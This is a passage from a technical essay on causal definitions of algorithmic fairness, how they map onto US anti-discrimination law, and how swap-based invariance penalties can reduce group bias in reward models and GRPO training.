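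$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_0] = \text{DE} - \text{IE} - \text{SE}$$

$$\text{DE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}\mid x_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_0}\mid x_0]$$

$$\text{IE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1,W_{x_0}}\mid x_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}\mid x_0]$$

$$\text{SE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x_1}\mid x_0] - \mathbb{E}[Y\mid x_1]$$

The minus signs are easier to follow as steps from one group's average to the other's. The members of group 0 have an average margin of 1.13. If the reward model treats them as group 1 and nothing else changes, the average rises to 1.23. If they are also given the experience and addresses they would have had as members of group 1, it rises to 1.73. They are still five years younger than the real members of group 1, whose average is 1.78.

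The three steps are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05. The formula measures the first step forwards and the other two backwards, so IE is −0.50 and SE is −0.05, and subtracting them gives

$$0.10 - (-0.50) - (-0.05) = 0.65$$

A negative indirect effect in this notation therefore means that the mediators favour group 1.

The last part is spurious in the sense that group does not cause it. It can also offset the other parts. If members of group 1 were five years younger instead of older, the gap would be 0.55, less than the total effect. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a firm hires men and women at the same rate only because an indirect effect of 14 percentage points is offset by a spurious part of the same size.

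Effects of opposite sign can also cancel within the direct effect. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire a young woman than an equally qualified young man, and 20 points less likely to hire an older man than an older woman. Half the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is zero. Averaging over the women alone, as the formula for the gap does, gives between 3 and 4 points, because more of the women are young. Among young applicants alone, the effect is the full 20 points, and under *Bostock* the average of zero would not be a defence.

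The split also depends on where the analyst places each variable. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a background variable because they do not want to claim that race causes location. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood because housing was historically segregated. If the analyst treated neighbourhood as a background variable in the applicant's case, the spurious part would rise from 0.05 to 0.35 and the total effect would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, although the reward model and the gap of 0.65 would stay the same.

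### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues call a score counterfactually fair if a person would have received it with the same probability had they belonged to another group. For a person in group $x$ with background $z$ and mediators $w$, and any other group $x'$, the condition is

$$P(Y_{x'} = y \mid X=x, Z=z, W=w) = P(Y_{x} = y \mid X=x, Z=z, W=w)$$

for every value $y$. The conditions after the bar identify the person in the actual world. They do not hold the mediators fixed in the imagined one, where everything that the attribute causes changes with it.

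The calculation takes three steps. Consider an applicant from group 0 who has six years of experience and lives outside the favoured neighbourhood. The analyst first infers the unrecorded factors that led to this record, then changes the applicant's group to 1, and finally recomputes everything that depends on group while holding those factors fixed. If being in group 1 adds exactly two years of experience for everyone, the applicant now has eight.

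Her address is harder to work out. Out of every 100 people in group 0, 70 live outside the favoured neighbourhood, compared with 20 out of every 100 in group 1. If the 100 people in group 0 had belonged to group 1 instead, at least 50 of those 70 would have lived inside it. All 70 might have, if 20 of the other 30 had lived outside. Her chance of having the better address would therefore have been between 71 and 100 per cent, and her expected margin would have been between 0.73 and 0.90 higher.

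More data on who lives where would not narrow this range, because nobody is ever observed in both groups. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, when there are mediators, data and a diagram alone do not generally determine the quantity that counterfactual fairness sets to zero. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) therefore estimate ranges instead of single values in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. The average total effect in the example is 0.60 whichever value in the range is correct, so a claim about the average is much easier to support than one about this applicant.

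A developer can avoid the calculation by using only variables that the attribute does not cause, which Kusner and colleagues prove is sufficient. The reward model could still use age, but it would have to replace experience with the part of each person's experience that group does not account for.

Separating the part of a feature that group membership explains from the rest may require knowing the group. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so a pricing formula that leaves out race overcharges them. Including race, at least in a linear model, makes the price counterfactually fair because the formula can subtract the part of the preference that race explains. An employer who did the same would be taking race into account, which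 would be disparate treatment if that doctrine bans any use of race.

People often confuse counterfactual fairness with the absence of a direct effect. Even Rho and colleagues introduce counterfactual fairness as changing a person's race "while holding all the other attributes unchanged", which describes the direct effect. In the applicant's case, this mistake replaces 0.60 with 0.10.

Neither condition implies the other. If the direct effect were zero, the total effect would still be 0.50. Conversely, Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company where women do better work than men, but a biased executive pays men more for equal work. The two influences cancel, so every woman earns what she would have earned as a man. The salaries are counterfactually fair even though the company underpays women for the work they do. Similarly, if the reward model's weight on group were −0.50 instead of 0.10,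 the average total effect would be zero, because the model would deduct half a point from every member of group 1 for their race.

Counterfactual fairness also differs from statistical parity (or demographic parity), although Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two are basically equivalent. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. The applicant example suggests that the equivalence can fail when something outside the model links the attribute to a background variable such as age. A reward model that used only age would be counterfactually fair but would still leave a gap of 0.05 between the groups. The two conditions coincide if there is no such link. Kusner and colleagues defend something close to that assumption by arguing that the causes of a protected attribute,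 such as a mother's race, should normally count as protected too. Plečko and Bareinboim reply that analysts can rarely measure all those causes. I think they have the better argument for hiring data, since few employers know why their applicants' ages differ by race.

### Proxies and resolving variables

Counterfactual fairness rules out the effects of both experience and neighbourhood. In 2017 Niki Kilbertus and colleagues proposed a way to treat the two effects differently. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A proxy is one that the attribute influences and that should not affect the decision. Telling them apart requires a moral or legal judgement about each variable, which no statistical test can replace. Department choice at Berkeley is a plausible resolving variable, if one thinks applicants chose freely.

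They defined a kind of discrimination for each. Unresolved discrimination occurs when the attribute reaches the outcome along a path that contains no resolving variable. If experience is resolving, the direct path and the path through neighbourhood are both unresolved. Proxy discrimination occurs when the outcome depends on a proxy, and one can test for it by intervening on the proxy itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(N=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(N=0)] = 0.60$$

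Here $do(N=1)$ means placing everybody in the favoured neighbourhood. The result is 0.60 instead of 0.30 because changing group from 0 to 1 raises the share of people in that neighbourhood by only 50 percentage points, whereas this intervention moves everybody. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) classes both definitions as group-level criteria, unlike counterfactual fairness, which concerns individuals.

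The two definitions differ on variables that nobody has classified, such as a gap in employment. The first treats a path through the gap as discriminatory until somebody justifies it, while the second treats the path as acceptable until somebody identifies the gap as a proxy. The first is closer to the business-necessity defence, which the employer has to prove.

### Matching effects to legal tests

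Plečko and Bareinboim made the most explicit attempt to match these quantities to the law. For disparate treatment, they start from the legal idea that a similarly situated person outside the protected class would have fared differently. If "similarly situated" means having the same background and mediators, that difference in outcome is the direct effect. For disparate impact, they reason that a neutral practice must work through other variables, so they look at the indirect and spurious effects. They represent business necessity as a set of variables that the decision-maker may use even though those variables produce a disparity.

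Plečko and Bareinboim turned the matching of causal effects to legal tests into a procedure called the Fairness Cookbook. The analyst sorts the variables into the standard fairness model and estimates the direct effect with a 95 per cent confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero counts as evidence of disparate treatment. If the overall interval includes zero, the analyst can look again within subgroups, such as younger applicants. The analyst then tests the indirect and spurious effects, skipping any covered by the business-necessity set. Any tested effect that is clearly different from zero counts as evidence of disparate impact. In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women, and Plečko and Bareinboim estimated a direct effect of nearly $10,000. They took this as evidence of disparate treatment, although census data do not record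 managers' decisions.

In its basic form, the Cookbook lets an employer justify either all the mediators or none, which is too coarse for one who can defend using experience but not neighbourhood. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that Plečko and Bareinboim's later version separates the individual variables, any of which may be a business necessity. Okanović and colleagues allow a path from the attribute to the outcome if it contains at least one variable from the business-necessity set. If neighbourhood helped people gain experience, their rule would allow the path through both as long as experience was in that set.

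The legal conception a constraint implements depends largely on which variables this set contains. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes a spectrum of fairness notions that differ only in the set's contents, and says that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which variables are included. *Mind the Gap* (2024) divides business necessity into a weak and a strong form, depending on whether a decision may add to a disparity that the prediction already contains.

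Suppose the applicant from group 0 sues, and the employer can show that experience predicts performance in this job but has no such evidence for neighbourhood or age. On the usual matching, her disparate treatment claim concerns the extra 0.10 the reward model would have given her if she had belonged to group 1 and had the same experience, address and age. Whether race was a but-for cause of her rejection then depends on whether that 0.10 would have changed the decision. The neighbourhood term does not count as disparate treatment on this matching, though a court might find that it does if the employer chose the term in order to exclude applicants of her race.

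A disparate impact claim starts from the whole gap of 0.65, or more exactly from the difference in selection rates that the gap produces. Business necessity justifies the 0.20 that runs through experience, which leaves 0.45 unjustified. The Cookbook assigns 0.10 of that to disparate treatment and 0.35 to disparate impact, of which 0.30 comes through neighbourhood and 0.05 from age.

The test under Title VII is whether the employer's practice caused the disparity, and here scoring people by age caused 0.05 of it. On that reading, the employer would have to justify the use of age as well. Analysts may still want to drop the 0.05 because group does not cause it. The imagined data scientist in the census example excuses the spurious part for much the same reason.

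If the employer justified the use of neighbourhood, the applicant could still propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as the same reward model without the neighbourhood term. This would reduce the gap from 0.65 to 0.35, leaving the direct effect and the contributions of experience and age. She would also have to show that the simpler model served the employer's purpose, which would require evidence about how well the people it selects do the job. Decomposing the reward margin cannot provide that evidence.

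## Where the match between causal effects and legal tests fails

The usual matching treats the direct effect of race on the rejected group 0 applicant's score, 0.10 of the reward margin, as disparate treatment and the rest of the unjustified gap as disparate impact. A court would not always divide the gap this way, because its decision might depend on facts missing from the causal diagram, such as why the employer used her address, whether anyone meant race to count, and what evidence the employer has that experience matters for the job.

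### Deliberate proxies

The reward model gives neighbourhood a weight of 0.60. The employer may have chosen that weight because people who live there tend to stay in the job longer, or because it wanted fewer applicants of her race and knew where they lived. The direct effect is 0.10 either way. But in the second case the employer has treated her worse because of race, so her disparate treatment claim should cover the neighbourhood term too. Chien and colleagues count the use of proxies as a possible form of disparate treatment, and say that fairness research often reduces the doctrine to the use of the protected variable itself.

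*Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (Harned and Wallach, 2020) gives a real example of an innocent proxy. In 2012 Xerox was using a vendor's system to predict which applicants would stay longest. The system had no data on race, but one of its best predictors was the distance from an applicant's home to the office, which is often correlated with race. Xerox had that variable withheld. If it had kept the variable, a rejected applicant would probably have had to argue disparate impact, because nobody had picked distance for its connection with race.

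A defender of the causal approach can reply that purpose is a causal matter too: if the employer would not have chosen 0.60 had every neighbourhood had the same racial mix, then race caused the choice. This seems right, but it concerns the employer's design decision rather than the applicant's score, so changing the race in her file cannot test it. An invariance penalty depends only on scores or answers, so it has the same value for both employers.

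### Intent and but-for causation in a learned model

Disparate treatment may also be narrower than a direct effect. Suppose the reward model learned the 0.10 from annotators' choices and nobody wrote it in. If the 0.10 changed the decision, race was a but-for cause of the applicant's rejection in the sense of *Bostock*. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough for disparate treatment.

*The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* traces the disagreement to the founding cases, which were decided when lawyers equated disparate treatment with intentional discrimination. If the two are different, the law might forbid every decision that would have been different but for race, or only intentional discrimination. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, argues against but-for causation as the standard. The two readings often give the same answer for a human manager,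 but they can easily give different answers for a learned model, which may respond to race although nobody wanted it to.

Harned and Wallach do not think that a machine's lack of motives rules out intentional discrimination, because courts do not require ill will. In their view, using race as an input is direct evidence of disparate treatment, even if race is only one of many inputs. They see little risk of such a claim if the developer withholds race, even though the model may reconstruct it from proxies. On this view, liability depends largely on whether race was an input. That is easy to check in a spreadsheet with a column for race, but much harder with a résumé, where the name is part of the text and nobody decided to include race as a feature.

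Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) carries the abstract of a newer paper by Edwin Eboigbe, which proposes separating three sources of bias. A rule deliberately written into the code falls under disparate treatment, and a pattern learned from skewed historical data falls under disparate impact. A design choice that nobody tested for discriminatory potential, such as which outcome to optimise, falls under a duty to investigate that the law has not yet developed much.

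Under this scheme, the applicant's 0.10 would be disparate treatment if a programmer had typed it in, but would fall under disparate impact if the reward model learned it from annotators. The categories overlap in practice, because the model learned the pattern only after a developer chose to optimise for annotators' preferences. Eboigbe warns that a good defence in one category can be self-defeating in another. For example, an employer who says that nobody looked at how the model treats race can answer a charge of intent, but also admits that nobody investigated.

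The employer's position probably weakens if it has run a paired test, found the 0.10 effect and kept using the model, because it can no longer say it was unaware of the effect. But knowing about an effect is not the same as wanting it, so a court that requires purpose could still find for the employer.

Even without the dispute over intent, a test for direct effects on decisions would miss some of what the statute forbids. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) write that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, seems to read Title VII as banning the direct effect of sex. They call this reading incomplete at best, because a plaintiff can also win by showing that sex was a motivating factor. If the applicant would have been rejected even with the extra 0.10, race lowered her score but had no direct effect on the decision.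 In this respect, a constraint on the reward margin is closer to the motivating-factor standard than a constraint on final decisions is.

### Disparate impact starts from the gap

A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact starts from the difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. According to Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, showing this difference for an algorithm is fairly simple and involves running the model on a population, separating the results by race and testing whether the difference is statistically significant. The plaintiff does not have to explain how the model works. The measured gap includes any spurious part, such as the 0.05 from age.

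The best reply is that courts do require causation. Xiang (2021) points out that the Supreme Court demanded a "causal connection" between the decision process and the disparity in *Inclusive Communities*, and sees causal inference as a way to reconcile fairness techniques with the law. But the cause that the plaintiff must identify is the employer's practice. If $G(p)$ is the difference in selection rates under practice $p$, and $p_0$ is the selection process without that practice, the relevant quantity is

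$$G(p) - G(p_0)$$

The total effect changes people's race and keeps the practice fixed, whereas this quantity changes the practice and leaves the people as they are.

In *Griggs*, Duke Power had not caused the gap in schooling between Black and white men in North Carolina. It lost because its diploma rule turned that gap into a gap in jobs, with no evidence that diplomas mattered for the work. Its liability did not depend on whether race affected schooling or was only correlated with it.

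A total effect of zero is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a practice to be lawful. A reward model that scored applicants only on age would have a total effect of zero, but a plaintiff could win if the model gave age enough weight to produce a large gap in selection rates and the employer had no evidence that age mattered for the job. A model that scored applicants only on experience would have a total effect of 0.20, but the employer could keep it by proving business necessity, unless the plaintiff found a better alternative.

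Even equal outcomes may not protect the employer. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written test used as one step in a promotion process, although the whole process had promoted Black candidates at a higher rate than white ones. If a court treated the neighbourhood term as a separate practice, the term's 0.30 would count against the employer even if another term cancelled it.

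Kim and Eisler prefer to treat the whole algorithm as the practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the plaintiffs challenged the discretion of thousands of managers and could not show a common way of using it. By contrast, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* described an AI screening system as a "unified policy". If the whole algorithm is the practice, terms that cancel each other out within one reward model would cause no legal harm. The court's choice of approach may depend on the statute's test of whether the parts are separable.

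### Business necessity depends on evidence

Two employers could use the same reward model and draw the same causal diagram for it. If one has records showing that experience predicts job performance and the other merely assumes it, only the first has a business-necessity defence.

Kim and Eisler argue that an employer that uses an algorithm must explain why it needs both the particular features and their particular weights. Suppose the first employer's records support a weight of 0.04 for each year of experience, but the reward model uses 0.10. Of the 0.20 effect that runs through experience, the records justify 0.08 and leave 0.12 unexplained. Okanović and colleagues' rule, which allows a path if it contains a business-necessity variable, would allow the full 0.20.

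An employer with good evidence can still lose if the plaintiff shows a less discriminatory alternative. Kim and Eisler cite research on "model multiplicity", the idea that many models can perform about equally well on one task. If so, a plaintiff may often be able to propose one with a smaller disparity, and can test it by retraining. A diagram of the employer's own model cannot show whether such an alternative exists, because that depends on what other models could be built.

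Plečko and Bareinboim could fairly reply that their framework takes the business-necessity set as an input, which somebody must choose before the mathematics starts. This defends the framework, but it does not help a developer who has to choose the set before there is any evidence. The problem is particularly bad for a general-purpose chatbot, because employers may use the same reward model's output to fill thousands of different jobs, and experience may be necessary for some and irrelevant to others.

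### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor and sociologist, deny that the direct effect has a clear meaning. The discussion so far has assumed that it does, even where it is the wrong legal quantity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann challenge modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram stands for a separate mechanism that can be changed without changing the others.

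Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to illustrate the problem. Belief in the infallibility of the Pope is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so a diagram with an arrow from being Catholic to holding that belief would present a constitutive relation as a causal one. Similarly, August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere and does not cause it to be summer. Some Catholics reject papal infallibility, but comparing them with other Catholics does not reveal the effect of Catholicism without the Pope.

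They argue that sex is similar. The Berkeley diagram treats sex as a trait that causes people to choose certain departments, but they think the expectation that men study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man. Comparing men and women who applied to the same department therefore does not isolate "sex on its own", because on their view sex does not exist apart from such expectations.

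Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. If she is right, no causal test can detect discrimination without a moral theory of how people ought to be treated. The objection also applies to path-specific effects, because calculating them still involves switching race at the top of the causal diagram and following the consequences down (essay in Phenomenal World, 2019).

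#### Changing the perception instead

The most common reply is that researchers only need to change what the decision-maker perceives. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers changed only the name that employers read, not anyone's race. The reply applies especially well to language models, since a tester can change one name and rerun the same model.

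However, it leaves out the indirect effects. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that an employer's perception of a candidate's race did not cause her present qualifications. It did not determine where our applicant lives either. This therefore excludes the effect of 0.50 that runs through experience and neighbourhood, along with most of what the usual matching assigns to disparate impact.

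The reply may not isolate a direct effect either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite studies in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. In their example, a prosecutor learns that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The files match on location, but only the white suspect's presence there is unexpected. Whether a study should hold location fixed depends on the moral question of which suspects ought to receive the same treatment.

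Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, agree that talking about perception only postpones the problem. Their answer uses two diagrams linked by a rule. Race can appear in the high-level diagram, while names, schooling and ancestry appear in the more detailed one. Modularity then has to hold only within each diagram. The two levels do not compete, just as one can say that a bird pecked at an object because it was crimson or because it was red, since red is a more general description of the same colour.

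This is a good answer to the technical objection, but it works neatly only if different ways of changing race in the detailed diagram have roughly the same effect, and they may not. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé could change the callback rate more or less than replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues accept that somebody must decide which changes matter and that the decision is partly moral. The majority and the dissent in *Bostock* disagreed about this when they chose what to hold fixed.

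A paired test is still meaningful under Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because a model that advances Greg and rejects Jamal with the same résumé is responding to the name. But the test alone cannot establish that the name stands for everything the law means by race. A developer takes a position on that when deciding which words to change.

### What counts as "direct"

The choice of variables is a problem even if one rejects Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account of race. Weinberger notes that the usual arrow from race to hiring could just as easily be drawn as an indirect path through the name on the application. An effect is direct only relative to a diagram, so every mediator the analyst adds can shrink the direct effect. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an analyst could treat each sentence of that reasoning as a mediator.

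Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Thought Branches*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same and changed only the name, which was stereotypically that of a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. They selected eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, and generated 500 chains of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name type.

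To see which sentences mattered, the researchers restarted the model once from each sentence and grouped similar sentences after replacing names and pronouns with neutral words. They measured a group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" answers after the model wrote one of its sentences. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified were among those that most raised the chance of a "no". The more a type of sentence raised the chance of a "yes" or a "no", the more its frequency tended to differ between Black women and white men, in the direction of the model's overall bias, though the correlation was modest (0.25).

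Macar and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis for each résumé, comparing Black women with white men and using the presence or absence of 16 types of sentence as mediators. On average, the sentences mediated 77.5 per cent of the combined effect of ethnicity and gender. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

The exact figure is uncertain because this part of the study did not use the restarts and relied on which sentences appeared together with which answers. A sentence can state a decision that the model has in effect already made. Macar and colleagues found that "Therefore, the answer is no" appeared with a "no" 99 per cent of the time but had almost no causal effect. Such sentences could inflate the mediated share. The study also covered only one small model and résumés chosen because the model's answers to them varied.

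Even a much lower figure would be a problem for the direct-effect reading of disparate treatment. If the diagram contains only the name, the résumé and the decision, the whole effect of changing the name is direct. If it also contains the model's sentences, only 22.5 per cent of the effect is direct. A name effect of 10 percentage points would then count as a direct effect of only 2.25 points, although the model and its decisions had not changed.

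A court should not accept the second diagram as a measure of disparate treatment. If a manager called a Black woman overqualified and hired a white man with the same résumé, her lawyer would argue that the remark was a pretext. Harned and Wallach cite experiments in which people choosing between applicants gave more weight to whichever qualification favoured the one they already preferred. In such a case the manager's reasoning is part of the discriminatory treatment, and holding it fixed would hide most of that treatment.

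The direct-effect reading can still hold if mediators are limited to facts about the applicant that existed before the decision-maker started work, such as her experience. Everything the model writes afterwards then counts as part of the decision. This limit comes from a legal view of whose conduct is being judged and does not follow from any statistical criterion.

If a developer changes the name in the prompt during training, keeps the reasoning the policy has already written and penalises any difference in reward, the penalty misses any effect the name has through the reasoning. To include that effect, the developer has to have the policy write new reasoning for each name.

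## Constraints that change only the mention of a group

The simplest way to train a model to ignore a group is to replace the words that mention it and penalise any change in the output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) develops this penalty for a classifier that flags toxic comments on internet forums. The baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance. Words like "gay" appeared often in comments that raters had marked as toxic, so the classifier had learned to treat these words themselves as signs of toxicity.

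To the ordinary training loss they added

$$\lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\Phi(x)}\,\big|g(x)-g(x')\big|$$

where $g$ is the classifier's score before conversion to a probability, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of copies of the comment $x$ in which another group's name replaces the original one. To save computation, they drew one copy at random for each comment.

A reward model scores an answer as well as a prompt, so the procedure has a few more steps. The developer writes a prompt $x$ about a female applicant and a copy $x'$ about a male one. If an answer $y$ mentions the applicant's sex, the developer swaps those words too, which gives $\tau(y)$. The reward model scores $y$ under $x$ and $\tau(y)$ under $x'$, and training penalises the difference:

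$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x,y)-r(x',\tau(y))\big|$$

This penalty is stricter than it needs to be, because it also falls on a constant added to every score under one name, which does not affect the policy. A developer can avoid this by comparing margins instead:

$$\Omega_{m} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x',\tau(y_1))-r(x',\tau(y_2))\big]\Big|$$

### What the swap holds fixed

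Papers that use the swap usually cite counterfactual fairness as their source. Demir and colleagues start from that definition and write each prompt as $T(C,a)$, where $a$ is the group words, $C$ is all the other content and $T$ is the template that joins them. Both prompts in a pair have the same $C$, which includes details such as an applicant's address and experience. But under the definition of Kusner and colleagues, those details would change along with the applicant's race if race affected them.

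The swap therefore removes the total effect of the written signal on the score, since nothing else in the résumé depends on the name at the top. For the applicant, this is only the direct effect of belonging to the group. Garg and colleagues say that their measure is more limited than general counterfactual fairness, and that they change words, not anyone's identity. They see some advantage in this, because replacing a word is well defined even for someone who doubts that race can be changed on its own. Choi and colleagues use "counterfactual fairness" to mean a form of conditional parity that involves no swap.

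The swap is closer to disparate treatment than to the other legal tests. It changes one thing at a time, following the test in *Bostock*. It also compares rewards pair by pair, so a higher reward for one woman cannot offset a lower reward for another.

### How reward models respond to group words

The prefix experiments by Kumar and colleagues are a swap test in which the group words appear in the answer. Their reward model for legal advice, built on Llama 2 7B, ranked answers that began with "I am a woman." above the same answers without the prefix in 98.8 per cent of comparisons.

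They also tested whether a prefix could outweigh the quality of the answer. Without prefixes, the model agreed with forum users' votes on 79 per cent of pairs. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer cut its accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." cut it by 15. On a human-resources forum, another Llama 2 7B reward model was only 47 per cent accurate, worse than chance, when the better answer began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman."

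The direction of the bias depended on the preference data. Reward models trained on four advice forums ranked the woman's prefix above the man's, and generally ranked "I am black." above "I am white." Those trained on a dataset of machine-written answers from the AI developer Anthropic ranked the version with no prefix highest, and tended to rank "I am white." above "I am black." The underlying language models differed before preference training but converged after training on the same forums, which is good evidence that most of the bias came from the preference data.

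To reduce the effect of prefixes, Kumar and colleagues added three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and kept the original human preference, which puts the swap in the data instead of the loss. After training, the model favoured neither gender prefix consistently, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed. Training with race prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, but by a smaller amount. The method assumes that a prefix never changes which answer people would prefer.

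Demir and colleagues ran a more natural test, with the group words in the prompt. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept those that contained no group words. They then scored each of these under both versions of its prompt with Skywork-Reward-V2, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. Since the answer was identical, any difference in score came from the prompt.

| | Race (white minus Black prompt) | Gender (male minus female prompt) |
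|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in reward | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Mean size of the shift, ignoring its sign | 0.508 | 0.437 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean shift for answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Mean shift for answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

Some sensitivity to a swap has nothing to do with the group. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender changed a model's answer to 14.9 per cent of 919 medical exam questions, but harmlessly rewording a sentence changed 14.1 per cent. Sensitivity to wording alone should favour each group about half the time, so the 69.0 and 73.8 per cent in the table look like real bias. However, a penalty on the size of the difference penalises both sensitivity to wording and bias.

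The law may not clearly separate bias from erratic responses to wording. An applicant meets a literal but-for test if changing her name would turn her rejection into an interview, even if rewording her cover letter would have done the same. The employer would reply that the model was erratic rather than biased.

### Why GRPO cancels only part of the shift

The last two rows of the table split the shift into two parts. For race, their average is

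$$\frac{0.331+0.153}{2}\approx 0.24$$

which is a constant preference for the white prompt, whatever the answer. Half their difference is

$$\frac{0.331-0.153}{2}\approx 0.09$$

which is a bonus that an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant is again about 0.24 and the own-prompt bonus about 0.15.

GRPO cancels the constant, because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt.

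The own-prompt bonus is different because it depends on what the answer contains. These answers have no group words, so the bonus must come from their advice, emphasis or tone. An identical bonus for all 16 would cancel as well. But if some answers earn a larger bonus because they better match what the reward model associates with white users, GRPO makes those answers more likely. The policy then learns to answer the two groups differently, even though GRPO never compares the groups.

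The Bradley-Terry loss does not put rewards under different prompts on a shared scale, so a raw difference between them can be misleading. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) scored fixed answers to 127 questions under seven conditions that varied the user's profile. All three reward models scored the same answer differently depending on the profile. One model gave its highest scores when the user was distressed and vulnerable, while another gave its lowest scores for that user. The paper concludes that training passes these biases on to the policy. The scores alone do not establish this, because part or all of each shift could be a constant that cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared.

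### Four ways to train on pairs

Demir and colleagues built a dataset of 2,582 prompt pairs from four public sources, with 1,636 pairs that differ in race and 946 that differ in gender. A language model wrote the pairs, adding a short description such as "I'm a black person" where the original prompt mentioned no group. A second language model labelled them under a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts:

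- 1,737 pairs are invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same advice, as with cooking instructions.
- 379 are dependent, meaning that a correct answer has to differ, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers.
- 466 are agnostic, meaning that either approach is acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

They applied their constraints only to invariant pairs. Garg and colleagues had faced the same problem with "That's so gay", an insult that has no equivalent with "straight". In one variant, they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

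All four of Demir and colleagues' objectives add a link between the two prompts to ordinary GRPO. Response Matching compares the policy's wording. At each position $t$ in an answer, let $q_t$ and $q'_t$ be the policy's probabilities for the next word or word fragment under $x$ and $x'$, given the same answer so far. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{JS}}(q_t,q'_t)\Big]$$

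where $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average:

$$r^{\text{pair}}(y)=\tfrac12\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big]$$

An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses credit. But nothing penalises the gap between its scores, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5.

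Reward Expectation Matching compares the average reward $\mu$ of the answers to $x$ with the average $\mu'$ of the answers to $x'$, and minimises

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2$$

In practice, GRPO needs a reward for each answer, so the researchers subtract a correction from the answer's usual standardised reward. For answer $i$ under $x$ the correction is

$$\alpha\,(\bar r_{-i}-\bar r')(r_i-\bar r_{-i})$$

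where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt and $\bar r'$ is the average under the other prompt. If answers to $x$ score higher on average, the correction lowers the reward of the best of them. Leaving answer $i$ out of the average keeps it from influencing the estimate of the gap that sets its own correction.

This objective is weak because rewards for different prompts don't share a scale. Suppose the policy gives a man and a woman equally good answers, but the reward model adds 1 to the score of every answer to the man's prompt, so the averages are 5 and 4. Training on the objective then changes the answers to close this gap, even though they were already equally good.

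Transformed Reward Expectation Matching avoids this by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt at a time. With $y$ drawn from the answers to $x$ and $y'$ from the answers to $x'$, it minimises

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')]-\mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

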